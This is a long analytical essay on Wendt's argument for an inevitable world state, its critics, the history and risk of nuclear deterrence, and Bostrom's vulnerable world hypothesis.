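Wendt concludes that fear will lead people to form a state only if they also become less self-interested and change their minds about who belongs to their group.

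### The struggle for recognition

Wendt draws on Hegel's idea of the struggle for recognition. People want to be safe, but they also want others to accept them as subjects with rights, and they will fight for that acceptance. If I recognize you, I accept limits on what I may do to you, and I owe you reasons if I overstep them. A master doesn't think he owes his slave reasons, and an army may think the same about its enemies.

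Wendt distinguishes thin recognition, which is the equal legal status of a person or a sovereign state, from thick recognition, which is respect for what makes someone special. A group might want respect as a great power or as God's chosen people. Such demands never end. Wendt argues that a world state only has to get people to pursue them without violence, and he doesn't expect it to satisfy them all.

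Wendt then makes two claims about how recognition works. The first is that when two parties recognize each other, they begin to form a "we", even if each granted recognition out of self-interest. For example, European states that accepted one another's sovereignty also became members of a rule-governed society that they were willing to defend against outsiders such as the Ottoman Empire.

The other is that one-sided recognition doesn't last. A master has to pay for guards and put up with reluctant work. Hegel added that the master can't get the respect he wants from the slave, because respect from someone he despises means little to him.

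This gives Wendt an answer to both of Kavka's objections. A state that is safe behind its nuclear deterrent may still lack recognition, and so have a reason to want change. And soldiers who see themselves as part of the same "we" as their commander may obey without a stronger force to compel them.

People clearly care about recognition. The wish to stay alive can't easily explain why anyone joins a dangerous revolution. But it is much less clear that unequal orders are bound to fall. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, and plenty of masters seem to have been satisfied with respect from other masters. Wendt accepts that unequal orders can last for centuries and even seem legitimate to the people at the bottom. He says these people may have an interest in recognition without knowing it. That may be true, but then neither a long peace nor an absence of complaints can count as evidence against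 him.

### Four kinds of anarchy

Wendt's path to a world state has five stages, and the first four are forms of anarchy. He presents them as problems that have to be solved, and accepts that history may skip some or move backwards.

In the first stage, a system of states, nobody recognizes anybody. States see one another as enemies and may do whatever they can get away with. If one state is much stronger, it conquers its neighbour. The conquered people will eventually try to break away unless the conqueror accepts them as equals. If the two states are evenly matched, they wear each other out, and rising military costs make it more attractive to give up and recognize each other. Wendt treats the Peace of Westphalia of 1648 as roughly this kind of settlement. (Andreas Osiander argued in 2001 that this is largely a myth, and that the treaties were mostly about the internal affairs of the Holy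 Roman Empire.)

The second stage is a society of states. Governments now accept one another's right to exist, but they may still fight over a province or a trade route. States survive these wars, but people die in them, and better weapons make them more expensive. People whose country is in no danger of disappearing have less reason to die for it, so Wendt expects them to press their leaders to stop fighting. He thinks democracy would help but may not be necessary. However, public opinion can also favor war, as in 1898, when many Americans were keener on a war with Spain than President McKinley was.

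Wendt says that if the Axis powers had won the Second World War, their subjects would either have revolted, restoring a world of separate states, or eventually have won recognition, creating a world state. He does not consider whether the Axis could have held its subjects down indefinitely, because he has already ruled that out.

Wendt's third stage is a world society, which states form once they give up war altogether. It is vulnerable because a revolution might bring an aggressive government to power somewhere, and no other state has a duty to help the victims. Suppose states A and B are at peace and state C threatens only B. If C conquers B, A will have a dangerous new neighbour, so A has a reason to defend B. Wendt expects states that defend each other to survive more often than those that don't.

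A state can have such a reason and fail to act on it. France had a treaty to defend Czechoslovakia and a strong interest in keeping the Czechoslovak army and fortifications out of German hands, but at Munich in 1938 it agreed to let Germany take the fortified borderlands. Wendt admits that states will sometimes miss these benefits. His argument then depends on the more loyal alliances winning in the long run, but aggressive states can form alliances too.

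The fourth stage is collective security, in which every state defends every other. Wendt sees early versions of it in NATO's survival after the Cold War and in the coalition that fought the Gulf War of 1991. Kant stopped at about this stage, where states are friends but each still decides for itself whether to keep its promises.

### The last step

In his draft, Wendt called going beyond a world in which every state defends every other "the most difficult step in the argument". He dropped that sentence from the published article, but still wrote that the need for anything more isn't immediately clear.

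Wendt finds two weaknesses in collective security. A state could legally leave the system and rearm. More importantly, a sovereign state keeps the right to decide that some foreigners no longer count and may be killed. Even if it promises never to use this right and keeps that promise for a long time, a change of policy could still put foreigners in danger.

This might explain why collective security is unstable, but it doesn't explain why states would move on to a world state when they could just as easily go back to being rivals. Wendt gives three reasons why they would move on.

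The first is the memory of disaster. The two world wars helped bring about European integration, and Wendt thinks a future disaster, perhaps a regional nuclear war, might do the same for the world. But memory had limited effect even in Europe. In 1954, only nine years after the Second World War, the French parliament rejected a treaty that would have created a common European army, and Europe still doesn't have one.

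Wendt's second reason is that it would be hypocritical for states not to make their commitment to one another binding. At this stage they already defend one another even when they aren't in danger themselves. He says their only reason not to bind themselves would be to leave room to change their minds, which people who consider themselves civilized and law-abiding would find hard to justify.

But there is another reason to refuse. I might be completely committed to respecting my neighbour's rights and still not want to give a third party the power to enforce them, because I'm not sure what else it would do with that power. Governments have the same worry about a world state, which might be unfair or incompetent, or be taken over by a rival.

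Wendt calls his third reason crucial. Recognition that depends on someone's goodwill isn't really recognition, he says, because a person with a right shouldn't have to rely on charity. The struggle for recognition will therefore continue until some authority can enforce it.

Canada is a good test of Wendt's argument. For most of the last century Canadians had no enforceable protection against the United States and didn't seem to feel they needed any. In 2025, when President Trump repeatedly said that Canada should become the fifty-first state, many of them came to see the risk Wendt describes, that another state's policy can change. But the Canadian government responded as worried states usually do under anarchy, by spending more on defence and signing a security partnership with the European Union, and did not ask for a world state.

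A deeper problem is that Kavka's regress applies to the world state too. Nobody stands above it to enforce its recognition of its own members, so if recognition that depends on goodwill isn't real, the world state can't offer real recognition either. Wendt might reasonably answer that courts, parliaments and member governments would keep the world state in check, as similar checks do in constitutional states today. But if divided powers can secure recognition without a higher enforcer, a union of mutual restraints like Deudney's might do so too, which would make the last step to a world state unnecessary.

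### Why the great powers would join

Small states have little to lose from a world state and may gain protection. The great powers can already do much of what they want, and Wendt regards them as the largest obstacle. He thinks they will eventually accept a world state because refusing will become more dangerous. Small states and armed groups will acquire more destructive weapons (he mentions North Korea and al-Qaeda), and smaller states may combine into new great powers. In the end, a great power will have to choose between facing growing threats and joining an order that gives everyone recognition.

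This leaves out the option of fighting back. A great power that feels threatened by small opponents can watch them more closely, build missile defences or attack them first. The United States did much of this after September 2001. Kavka's first objection applies here too, because a small state with a nuclear deterrent has less need for a world state's protection. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, three years after Wendt's article, and its government has shown no interest in giving up the bomb for a place in a system of enforceable law.

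### The moral argument of 2015

Wendt seems to have been dissatisfied with the last step of his argument, because he replaced much of it in the lecture. In 2003 he had tried to show that a world state was coming whether or not anyone liked the idea. In 2015 he still thought so, but he now said that the case that one was desirable was an essential part of the explanation.

Wendt starts by assuming that liberal democracy has spread everywhere and that states no longer fight. He then argues that such a world would contradict its own principles. Liberals believe that everyone has the same basic rights, regardless of the circumstances of their birth. But a person born in Bangladesh can't simply move to the United States, and Iraqis whose relatives died in the American invasion have nobody to appeal to. Supporters of democracy believe that power should answer to the people it affects, but American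 power affects Canadians and Iraqis, who can't vote in American elections. Letting each people govern itself doesn't solve the problem, because someone first has to decide who belongs to the people, and those left out have no say in that decision.

Wendt concedes that nobody could force the United States to join a world state. He expects Americans to join eventually because they would want respect freely given by other nations, and because staying out would be hypocritical.

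People can live with hypocrisy for a long time. The United States declared in 1776 that all men are created equal but kept slavery for another 89 years, until a civil war ended it. Wendt's argument also depends on liberal democracy spreading everywhere, and it has been declining. The research group Freedom House recorded a decline in global freedom in each of the nineteen years up to 2024.

His point about migration doesn't fit his own definition either, because a world state that controlled only organized violence could leave every border closed. And if the last step depends on persuading Americans that a world state is right, that step might fail, so it is hard to see how the outcome could be inevitable.

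### Would recognition leave room for difference?

The political scientist Timothy Burns spoke alongside Wendt at Hiram College in Ohio. He denied that the evidence supports Wendt's claim that a world state is inevitable, but he focused on whether anyone should want one. Burns (2015), in *What's Wrong With a World State*, argues that people learn courage, honesty and loyalty from particular families, religions and nations. He says a world state would have to weaken these attachments because they set people against one another. He cites Churchill's 1940 speech about Britain's finest hour and says that a world state would leave no room for such hours. That seems like a benefit to me, because Britain was responding to Nazi aggression.

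Burns's other main argument is stronger. Wendt says that a world state would protect differences between groups. Burns replies that nations can recognize one another as equals only if each gives up the parts of its way of life that deny equality to others, and that the remaining differences would matter about as much as flavours of ice cream. He expects officials to police private life to make sure that everyone shows everyone else enough respect.

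Wendt can say that his world state would control only violence, so it would have no reason to interfere in private life. But he also says that it will last only if it recognizes every individual as an equal. If a member country denied women or a religious minority equal rights and the world state didn't intervene, these people would go on struggling for recognition, and by Wendt's own theory the world state would be unstable. Intervening would make it more like the state that Burns fears, and Wendt doesn't say how much it would have to intervene.

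Wendt's complaint is that states can kill foreigners without answering to anyone. Burns is less fair on this point, claiming that Wendt opposes killing even in legitimate self-defence.

In *On Human Conduct* (1975), the philosopher Michael Oakeshott distinguished associations that pursue a shared purpose, as a company does, from those whose members share only a set of rules, as road users do. He thought that people in an association with a purpose remain free only if they can leave, so a state, which is hard to leave, should limit itself to rules. This argument applies even more strongly to a world state, because there would be no other state to move to. A world state that only enforced rules against violence might satisfy Oakeshott, and it would avoid much of what worries Burns. But Wendt also wants its members to share a collective identity strong enough to let them act as one agent, which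 seems closer to an association with a shared purpose.

### Does recognition unite people or divide them?

Nationalism is about recognition, and over the last century it has mostly broken up political units. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 today. Wendt treats this as support for his argument, because he thinks people who have been ruled by an empire have to win recognition as a nation before they can freely join something larger.

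This sometimes happens, as when Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the Soviet Union in 1991 and joined the European Union and NATO in 2004. But Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905, and its voters rejected membership in the European Community in 1972 and the European Union in 1994. Britain was fully recognized as an equal member of the European Union and still voted to leave in 2016, partly because many voters wanted decisions made at home. Recognition seems to make a larger union possible but not to give people much reason to want one.

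Some kinds of recognition can't be shared. A government that wants respect as a great power wants to rank above other governments, so not every government can have that respect. Wendt expects a world state to restrain such ambitions by law. It may be able to do so once it exists, but these ambitions could stop it from forming.

Wendt also asks who would recognize the world state, since it would have no outsiders. He answers that its members would, and that it could define itself against its violent past, as Germany defines itself against the Nazi period. This could work for a few generations, but Germany also has neighbours who remember that past, and a world state would have no neighbours.

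### Can people choose otherwise?

The political scientist Vaughn Shannon criticized Wendt's theory on constructivist grounds in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project* (2005). Constructivists think that structures shape people but that people can also change the structures. Shannon argues that Wendt both neglects human choice and relies on it, and that a world state is possible but not inevitable. He adds that talk of inevitability distracts from the more useful question of which conditions would make a world state possible.

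Wendt had already tried to allow for human choice in the original article. He wrote that people choose the route to a world state and how fast they get there, and that they are responsible for what happens on the way. He also warned that people who believe in an inevitable future might try to force it on others, as the Bolsheviks did. In his published exchange with Shannon, Wendt added that teleological thinking makes people aware of how their daily actions help or hinder the outcome. He argued that it also gives them hope and the belief that humanity as a whole can decide its own fate.

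These may be good reasons for thinking about a world state, but they don't show that one is coming. If humanity can decide its own fate, it can presumably decide against a world state. Wendt would have to say that humanity can only put the decision off, which is the claim in dispute.

Dillon Tatum raised a related objection in *The Paradox of Path Dependence*, published by E-International Relations. Small accidents can lock people into an arrangement they might not have chosen. His example is the typewriter keyboard layout, which remained in use after the typewriter because so many people had learned it. Tatum concludes that chance events make the future of any institution nearly impossible to predict.

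This goes too far, since nobody can predict the marble's route either, and it still ends up at the bottom of the bowl. But the keyboard shows that a process with strong feedback can have several possible end points. Anarchy might be one of them, because nearly every government already has an army, a foreign ministry and a habit of putting its own interests first, and changing these gets no easier with time.

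### Two steps forward

Wendt says that his theory allows for setbacks, and that two steps forward will eventually make up for any step backwards. It is hard to see what could refute the theory, because he sets no time limit and counts mergers of political units as progress towards a world state and breakups as preparation for one.

Wendt's best evidence is an estimate by the anthropologist Robert Carneiro that the world had about 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC. It now has about 200. In the lecture, Wendt asks why this consolidation would stop at two states that balance each other forever.

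The past pace of mergers doesn't support Wendt's timetable, though. Going from 600,000 communities to 200 in 3,000 years means halving the number between eleven and twelve times, or about once every 260 years. Getting from 200 to one would take between seven and eight more halvings, or roughly 2,000 years at the same average pace. In the lecture, Wendt places the 600,000 communities 5,000 years ago, which would make the pace even slower. Most of the early mergers also involved villages and tribes that couldn't destroy their conquerors, so we can infer little from them about mergers between nuclear powers.

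The lecture mentions two more signs of progress. Wendt expected the European Union to integrate further on defence soon, and he thought great powers were increasingly asking the United Nations to approve their wars, as they did over Libya in 2011. Britain voted to leave the Union a year after the lecture appeared. In 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine and vetoed the Security Council resolution condemning the invasion. Wendt could call these events setbacks. But if every failed expectation counts as a setback, the theory makes no predictions for any period we could check.

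A possible event is certain to happen eventually only if its chance of happening doesn't shrink too quickly. Suppose the chance of forming a world state is 1 per cent this year and falls by a fiftieth of its value each year, perhaps because governments get used to living with deterrence. Then there is about a 60 per cent chance that a world state never forms.

Humanity also has to survive until a world state forms. Wendt admits in a note that an asteroid, a plague or an ecological collapse could prevent one, and he compares this to a puppy that dies before it grows up. He doesn't count extinction as an end-state, because a dead system is no longer a system. That definition may be sensible, but it doesn't make extinction any less likely. If the yearly chance of forming a lasting world state were 1 per cent and the yearly chance of a war that ended civilization for good were half that, the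 world state would come first only about two times in three.

Such a war would also differ from an asteroid strike, which comes from outside the system, because Wendt's own theory says that anarchy makes states build more and more destructive weapons. The process that is supposed to unite states could therefore destroy them, and his theory doesn't show that it will unite them first. He could avoid this problem by claiming only that a world state is inevitable if humanity survives long enough. But he would still have to rule out a lasting nuclear stand-off and an unequal world empire that represses its subjects. Advanced AI might make such an empire easier to sustain if its rulers no longer needed willing soldiers.

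## Eighty years of nuclear weapons without a world state

Eighty years of history have tested the arguments for a world authority. Deudney recalls that many early one-worlders expected a nuclear war unless states changed the world order, and thought there was very little time left. In 1960 the physicist and novelist C. P. Snow told American scientists it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years at most. Craig still holds that a nuclear war will eventually happen if states keep their nuclear arsenals and remain in anarchy, though he gives no date.

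No government has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, and no world state has formed. Nor have states merged into larger ones. The growth in membership that the United Nations' *About UN* records, from 51 to 193, overstates the change, because some independent countries, such as Switzerland and defeated Japan, were outside the organization in 1945. But most of the growth came from the break-up of empires, which is the opposite of what anyone would expect if political units grew as weapons reached further. (Herz had noticed this by 1968 and took back much of his forecast.)

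### Nine arsenals

President Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and many countries that could build one have chosen not to. Nearly all of these accept international inspectors under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, with far less certainty about their neighbours than the great powers demanded in 1946. But many of them are protected by an American guarantee or have no nuclear rival, so their restraint is weak evidence of what Russia or the United States would accept.

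The nuclear powers themselves agreed to several limits during the Cold War. They stopped testing in the atmosphere and kept the weapons out of orbit, and the superpowers first capped their missiles and then cut them. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, put the total at 12,187 in January 2026. The total is still falling only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired warheads. The number available for use rose by roughly 130 in a year, to about 9,745, and more than 2,000 of those are on missiles kept on high alert. China has about 620 warheads, but it now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

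Most of the treaties have ended. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and, after accusing Russia of cheating, the one banning intermediate-range missiles in 2019. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found in December that there were still no negotiations. New START's expiry also ended the official declarations that Kristensen and Korda had used to count warheads, so each side now knows less about the other's arsenal.

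In May 2026 the conference that reviews the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the war over Iran and the nuclear powers' unwillingness to talk seriously about disarmament. On 19 November the leaders of the United States, Russia and China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen. They repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing the risk of one. The Arms Control Association points out that the three governments have had such a dialogue with France and Britain since 2010, and that it has produced nothing tangible.

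### The case that deterrence works

Many scholars think the one-worlders underrated deterrence. Waltz's *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981) begins its argument by distinguishing defence, which makes an attack fail, from deterrence, which means that even a successful attack would do the attacker more harm than good. The loss of Herz's hard shell takes away only defence.

Waltz then explains why the threat should make leaders careful. Britain and France blundered into the Crimean War in the 1850s because they expected an easy win. No leader can expect that against a nuclear power. Even if fighting starts, retaliation becomes more likely as one side nears a large victory, so only small gains are safe to pursue, and those are hardly worth a war. A state that can deter attack also has less need to conquer territory as a buffer. Waltz wrote that "a happy nuclear past leads many to expect an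 unhappy nuclear future," but he saw no good reason to expect new nuclear states to behave worse than the old ones had.

Robert Jervis drew more specific predictions from similar reasoning in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). If each superpower could strike back whatever the other did, they should remain at peace and have few crises. Having more warheads should give neither side an advantage, and the status quo should be fairly easy to keep. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald reviewed these predictions thirty years later in Gavin's *Book Review Roundtable*. The superpowers did stay at peace, but they kept seeking superiority and missile defences despite having secure deterrents. India and Pakistan have had repeated crises since both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In May 2025 the two countries attacked each other with missiles, drones and aircraft for four days.

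The war in Ukraine is also mixed evidence. When Russia invaded in 2022, President Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never seen in their history. *The limits of nuclear threats* (Podvig, 2026) describes how the almost universal condemnation that followed put Russia on the defensive, and Russian officials denied any plan to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine. Western governments armed Ukraine but did not send their own troops to fight, and Russia has not invaded a NATO member. Deterrence seems to be working in both directions, but the peace between Russia and NATO is tense. Four days after the Shenzhen meeting, *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026) reported that former president Dmitry Medvedev had said NATO and Ukraine had already created situations in which Russia considered a nuclear strike. Medvedev often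 says such things and has little direct power. In the same week, an American envoy said Putin had given assurances that he did not intend to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine (Lemon, *Russian Diplomat Warns Nuclear War 'Inching Closer' With NATO*).

Nuclear weapons may not fully explain the long peace. Waltz himself gave half the credit to there being only two superpowers, each of which could easily see who threatened it. The peace continued after that condition ended in 1991, which supports the nuclear explanation. But Waltz also thought that rivalries among three or more great powers were harder to judge and more likely to end in war, and China's build-up is creating such a rivalry. John Mueller has argued since the 1980s that the world wars had already made rich countries unwilling to fight one another. Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that, given how irregularly large wars have occurred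 since 1823, the peace would have to last at least another century before anyone could rule out chance.

Deterrence helped create some of the crises it survived. Gavin doubts that there would have been a Berlin crisis around 1960 without nuclear weapons, because the United States would have been very unlikely to promise to defend a city deep inside enemy territory with conventional forces alone.

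### Close calls

The rival explanation for the absence of nuclear war is luck, meaning that the outcome depended on something other than governments' controls. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American crews dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine, B-59, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to Nautilus, two of the three senior officers on the submarine thought a war had started and wanted to fire the torpedo, but the third, Vasily Arkhipov, vetoed it. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, places the most dangerous moment later, after the submarine had surfaced and an American aircraft had startled its captain. Both accounts rely on what crew members remembered decades afterwards.

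Arkhipov's veto depended on chance, though one could call it a safeguard doing its job. He was chief of staff for the whole group of submarines and happened to be travelling in that one. Of the other three boats, only the one carrying the group's commander had anyone comparable aboard.

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. In 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile. Compact's *America Is Sleepwalking Into Nuclear War* lists these two incidents and the Cuban missile crisis as the documented cases in which nuclear war nearly happened. It also says Petrov refused to order a retaliatory strike, but he had no power to order one. His decision still mattered, because his superiors would have had only minutes to check a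 warning he had endorsed.

Historians have found other stories to be less dramatic than first told. Many accounts of the 1962 crisis claim that the Soviet commander in Cuba, General Pliyev, could have fired nuclear weapons at an American landing on his own authority. Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis* traces this claim to a draft order that nobody signed or sent, and concludes that he probably had no such authority.

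Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, argues that governments have learned too little from these episodes because they assume that nuclear weapons automatically make leaders afraid, and that fear makes them careful. He tested this against French records of the Cuban crisis. Aberystwyth University's *Nuclear war* (2022) summarizes his finding that French and Chinese leaders were less frightened than one might expect, and took the peaceful ending as proof that the danger can be managed. The finding is a useful warning about overconfidence, but it is weaker evidence on whether fear restrained the leaders in Washington and Moscow, who had to choose between war and peace.

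*Too Close for Comfort*, which Pelopidas wrote in 2014 with Patricia Lewis and two others, lists 13 cases of near nuclear use since 1962. If each case had a 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war, the world had about an even chance of getting through all 13, but if the risk was 1 per cent each time, it had about an 88 per cent chance. So we can't tell from the count alone how lucky the world was. Unal (2022) notes that scholars still disagree about which incidents were close calls, and *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) describes a similar split over how dangerous nuclear crises are in general.

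### Smoke

The damage from one failure would depend partly on how the climate responded. Nuclear explosions over cities would start huge fires. If the fires were hot enough, they would push soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that normally washes it out, and the soot would block sunlight for years. Harvests would fail far from any target. Richard Turco and four colleagues, including Carl Sagan, named this effect "nuclear winter" in 1983. Three years later, Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider found much milder cooling with a better climate model and suggested "nuclear fall" as a more accurate name.

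Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. Alan Robock and colleagues estimated in 2007 that a war using most of the American and Russian arsenals of the time would produce 150 million tonnes of soot and cool the planet by 7 or 8 degrees Celsius. Lili Xia and colleagues used the same amount of soot in crop models in 2022 and calculated that more than five billion people could starve. Robock's group also expected serious cooling from a smaller war in which India and Pakistan used a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, modelled the fires from that smaller war in 2018 and found that most of the soot would stay low enough for rain to remove it. Robock's side replied that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel on the ground. The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody has taken measurements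 of a modern city burning.

If the higher estimates are right, a nuclear war would also endanger countries that took no part in it, which strengthens the case for a common authority. But deterrence would be stronger too, because a successful first strike would starve the attacker's own people even if the victim never fired back. Waltz's *Nuclear Myths and Political Realities* (1990) treats as a myth the idea that a breakdown of deterrence would mean Armageddon. Waltz might be right about a war that stopped after two or three bombs.

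### What 81 quiet years can show

If the chance of nuclear war is 1 per cent every year, independent of what happened in other years, the probability of 81 years in a row without one is 0.99^81, or about 44 per cent. Someone who put the yearly risk at 1 per cent in 1945 therefore has no reason to be surprised that there has been no nuclear war since.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 quiet years | Chance that the next 100 are quiet |
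| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | 90% |
| 0.5% | 67% | 61% |
| 1% | 44% | 37% |
| 2% | 19% | 13% |
| 3.6% | 5% | 3% |
| 5% | 2% | 0.6% |

Statisticians often reject a hypothesis if what happened would have had less than a 5 per cent chance under it. By that test, the record rules out a yearly risk above roughly 3.6 per cent. Snow's prediction of certainty within ten years was clearly wrong, and so are estimates of 5 or 10 per cent a year.

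The record does little to distinguish between risks below that limit. It only about doubles the odds of an annual risk of 0.1 per cent relative to one of 1 per cent, though the two imply very different chances that deterrence fails within a century. Someone who started out thinking that 0.1, 1 and 5 per cent were equally likely should now give them probabilities of about 67, 32 and 1 per cent. That change is substantial and favours Waltz, but it leaves a one-in-three chance that the annual risk is 1 per cent or more, in which case deterrence will more likely than not fail within a hundred years.

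The risk has varied, and was surely higher in October 1962 than in 1995, so the limit applies roughly to the average over the whole period. That average may be a poor guide to a future with three large arsenals and no treaties between them. Two rival nuclear powers have existed only since 1949, which raises the limit slightly.

Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) explains why counting past cases can't produce a much better estimate. Forecasters improve by comparing many predictions with what happened, and there has been only one war with nuclear use, against a country that did not know the weapon existed. Hellman recommends borrowing from the engineers who assess nuclear reactors. Without waiting for meltdowns, they estimate how often a first fault occurs and how often each safeguard then fails, and multiply. A crude version for nuclear war starts with one crisis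 like Cuba in 81 years. Kennedy put the chance of war in that crisis at between one in three and even. Using one in three gives a yearly risk from such crises of about 0.4 per cent, while one in a hundred would give about 0.01 per cent. The method shows which probabilities people need to argue about, but it can't supply them, and Hellman admits that a crisis isn't like a cooling pump that either works or doesn't.

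Scott Sagan, Waltz's opponent in a long debate over the spread of nuclear weapons, expects accidents and careless organizations to cause a disaster eventually. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate unfair because Sagan has to be right only once and Waltz every time. Waltz could reasonably object that he was comparing risks. If nuclear weapons prevent another world war, they might be worth a small chance of something worse.

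### Only survivors can look back

A clean record also calls for caution because people can only look back on a history that they survived. If a thousand planets like this one each had a 3.6 per cent yearly chance of a war that kills everybody, about 50 would still have people on them after 81 years. Historians on all 50 would look back on 81 years without such a war, and some would conclude that the risk must be low. But they would see the same record if the risk were tiny. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this kind of blind spot an "anthropic shadow" in 2010.

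Philosophers disagree about whether having survived is evidence that the risk was low. Some argue that survivors can learn nothing about the risk from their survival, because they could not have observed anything else. Others argue that it is evidence, because survival is more likely if the risk was low. John Leslie illustrates the second view with a man who faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen and finds that they all missed. The man could not have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose.

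The problem is also limited, because it applies fully only to a war that leaves nobody alive. If an exchange between India and Pakistan had killed fifty million people in 2002, plenty of historians would have survived to record it. The limit of 3.6 per cent therefore holds quite well for limited nuclear wars and much less well for a war that kills everyone, if any nuclear war could. If at least some nuclear wars would stop early, the absence of limited wars is also indirect evidence about total ones.

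### The same sum for a world state

A world state could also turn into a tyranny or break up in civil war, and even small yearly risks of either add up. James Fearon and David Laitin counted 127 civil wars in 73 countries between 1945 and 1999. Across all the countries in their study, that is about two civil wars for every hundred years a country existed. Rich, stable countries have far fewer, but a world state would begin with every existing border dispute and ethnic conflict, and with no record of stability.

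States would also have to form a world state without starting the war they were trying to avoid. Suppose, with invented numbers, that setting one up has a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and that the new state then has a 0.3 per cent chance each year of becoming a lasting tyranny or falling into a catastrophic war. Its chance of a good first century is 0.9 × 0.997^100, or about 67 per cent. Deterrence does better only if its yearly risk is below about 0.4 per cent, and the record since 1945 is compatible with a risk above or below that level. The calculation treats a tyranny and a nuclear war as equally bad, so anyone who thinks one is much worse would have to adjust it.

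Any arrangement needs a lower yearly risk of failure to last longer. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, either deterrence or a world state would need a yearly risk of about one in ten thousand. Nobody could confirm such a figure from experience, since by the shortcut above it would take about 30,000 years without a failure.

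## Bostrom: the argument extended to all dangerous technology, including AI

Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, partly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to produce. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) asks what would have happened if making a bomb had been easy. His answer extends the argument about nuclear weapons to any technology, including those nobody has invented yet.

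Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck rather than by careful policy.

### Easy nukes

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read that Lord Rutherford had dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine". This annoyed him, and on a walk he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom imagines Szilard also discovering that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by sending a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

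Szilard would have wanted to keep this secret, but he could hardly persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If he had convinced President Roosevelt to close every physics department, the dismissed physicists would have wondered what the danger was, and some would have worked it out. Confiscating the materials would have been no easier, since glass, metal and batteries are so common.

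Extortionists, people with grudges and curious people would then have destroyed many cities. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the survivors leave the cities and give up electricity and glass. They live with informants and police raids, and the authorities execute people on the spot for owning banned materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build a bomb.

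A nuclear bomb can't be made from glass and batteries, but nobody could have been sure of that before physicists understood the atom. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, recalls that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said, speaking as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen also calculates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 to buy as electricity. Nuclear bombs are expensive because the uranium or plutonium they need is hard to make, and that could have been otherwise.

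### The hypothesis

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities "that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three parts:

1. **Limited preventive policing.** States can't watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
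2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve problems that require states to cooperate, especially when their vital security interests are at stake.
3. **Diverse motives.** A large number of people and states act from the usual human range of motives. Many want money, power or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

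Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent is now about 1.2 billion people and, as a share of humanity, more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the 1918 flu. World output fell by 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. Bostrom set the threshold well short of extinction because people who dislike surveillance or world government might accept either one to prevent a disaster of this size.

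Bostrom calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Four kinds of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by what makes them dangerous.

| Type | Example | Where the danger comes from | Main remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Easy nukes | Many people can cause mass destruction, and a few want to | Policing individuals |
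| 2a | Safe first strike | Powerful actors have a reason to use a devastating capability | Governing states |
| 2b | Worse global warming | A great many people gain by doing a little damage each | Governing states |
| 0 | Surprising strangelets | A technology has a hidden flaw | Caution before using it |

A Type-1 technology can be harder to use than a battery and two sheets of glass if it is destructive enough. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one crude nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could instead make a pathogen that killed billions, a single success anywhere would be enough to devastate civilization.

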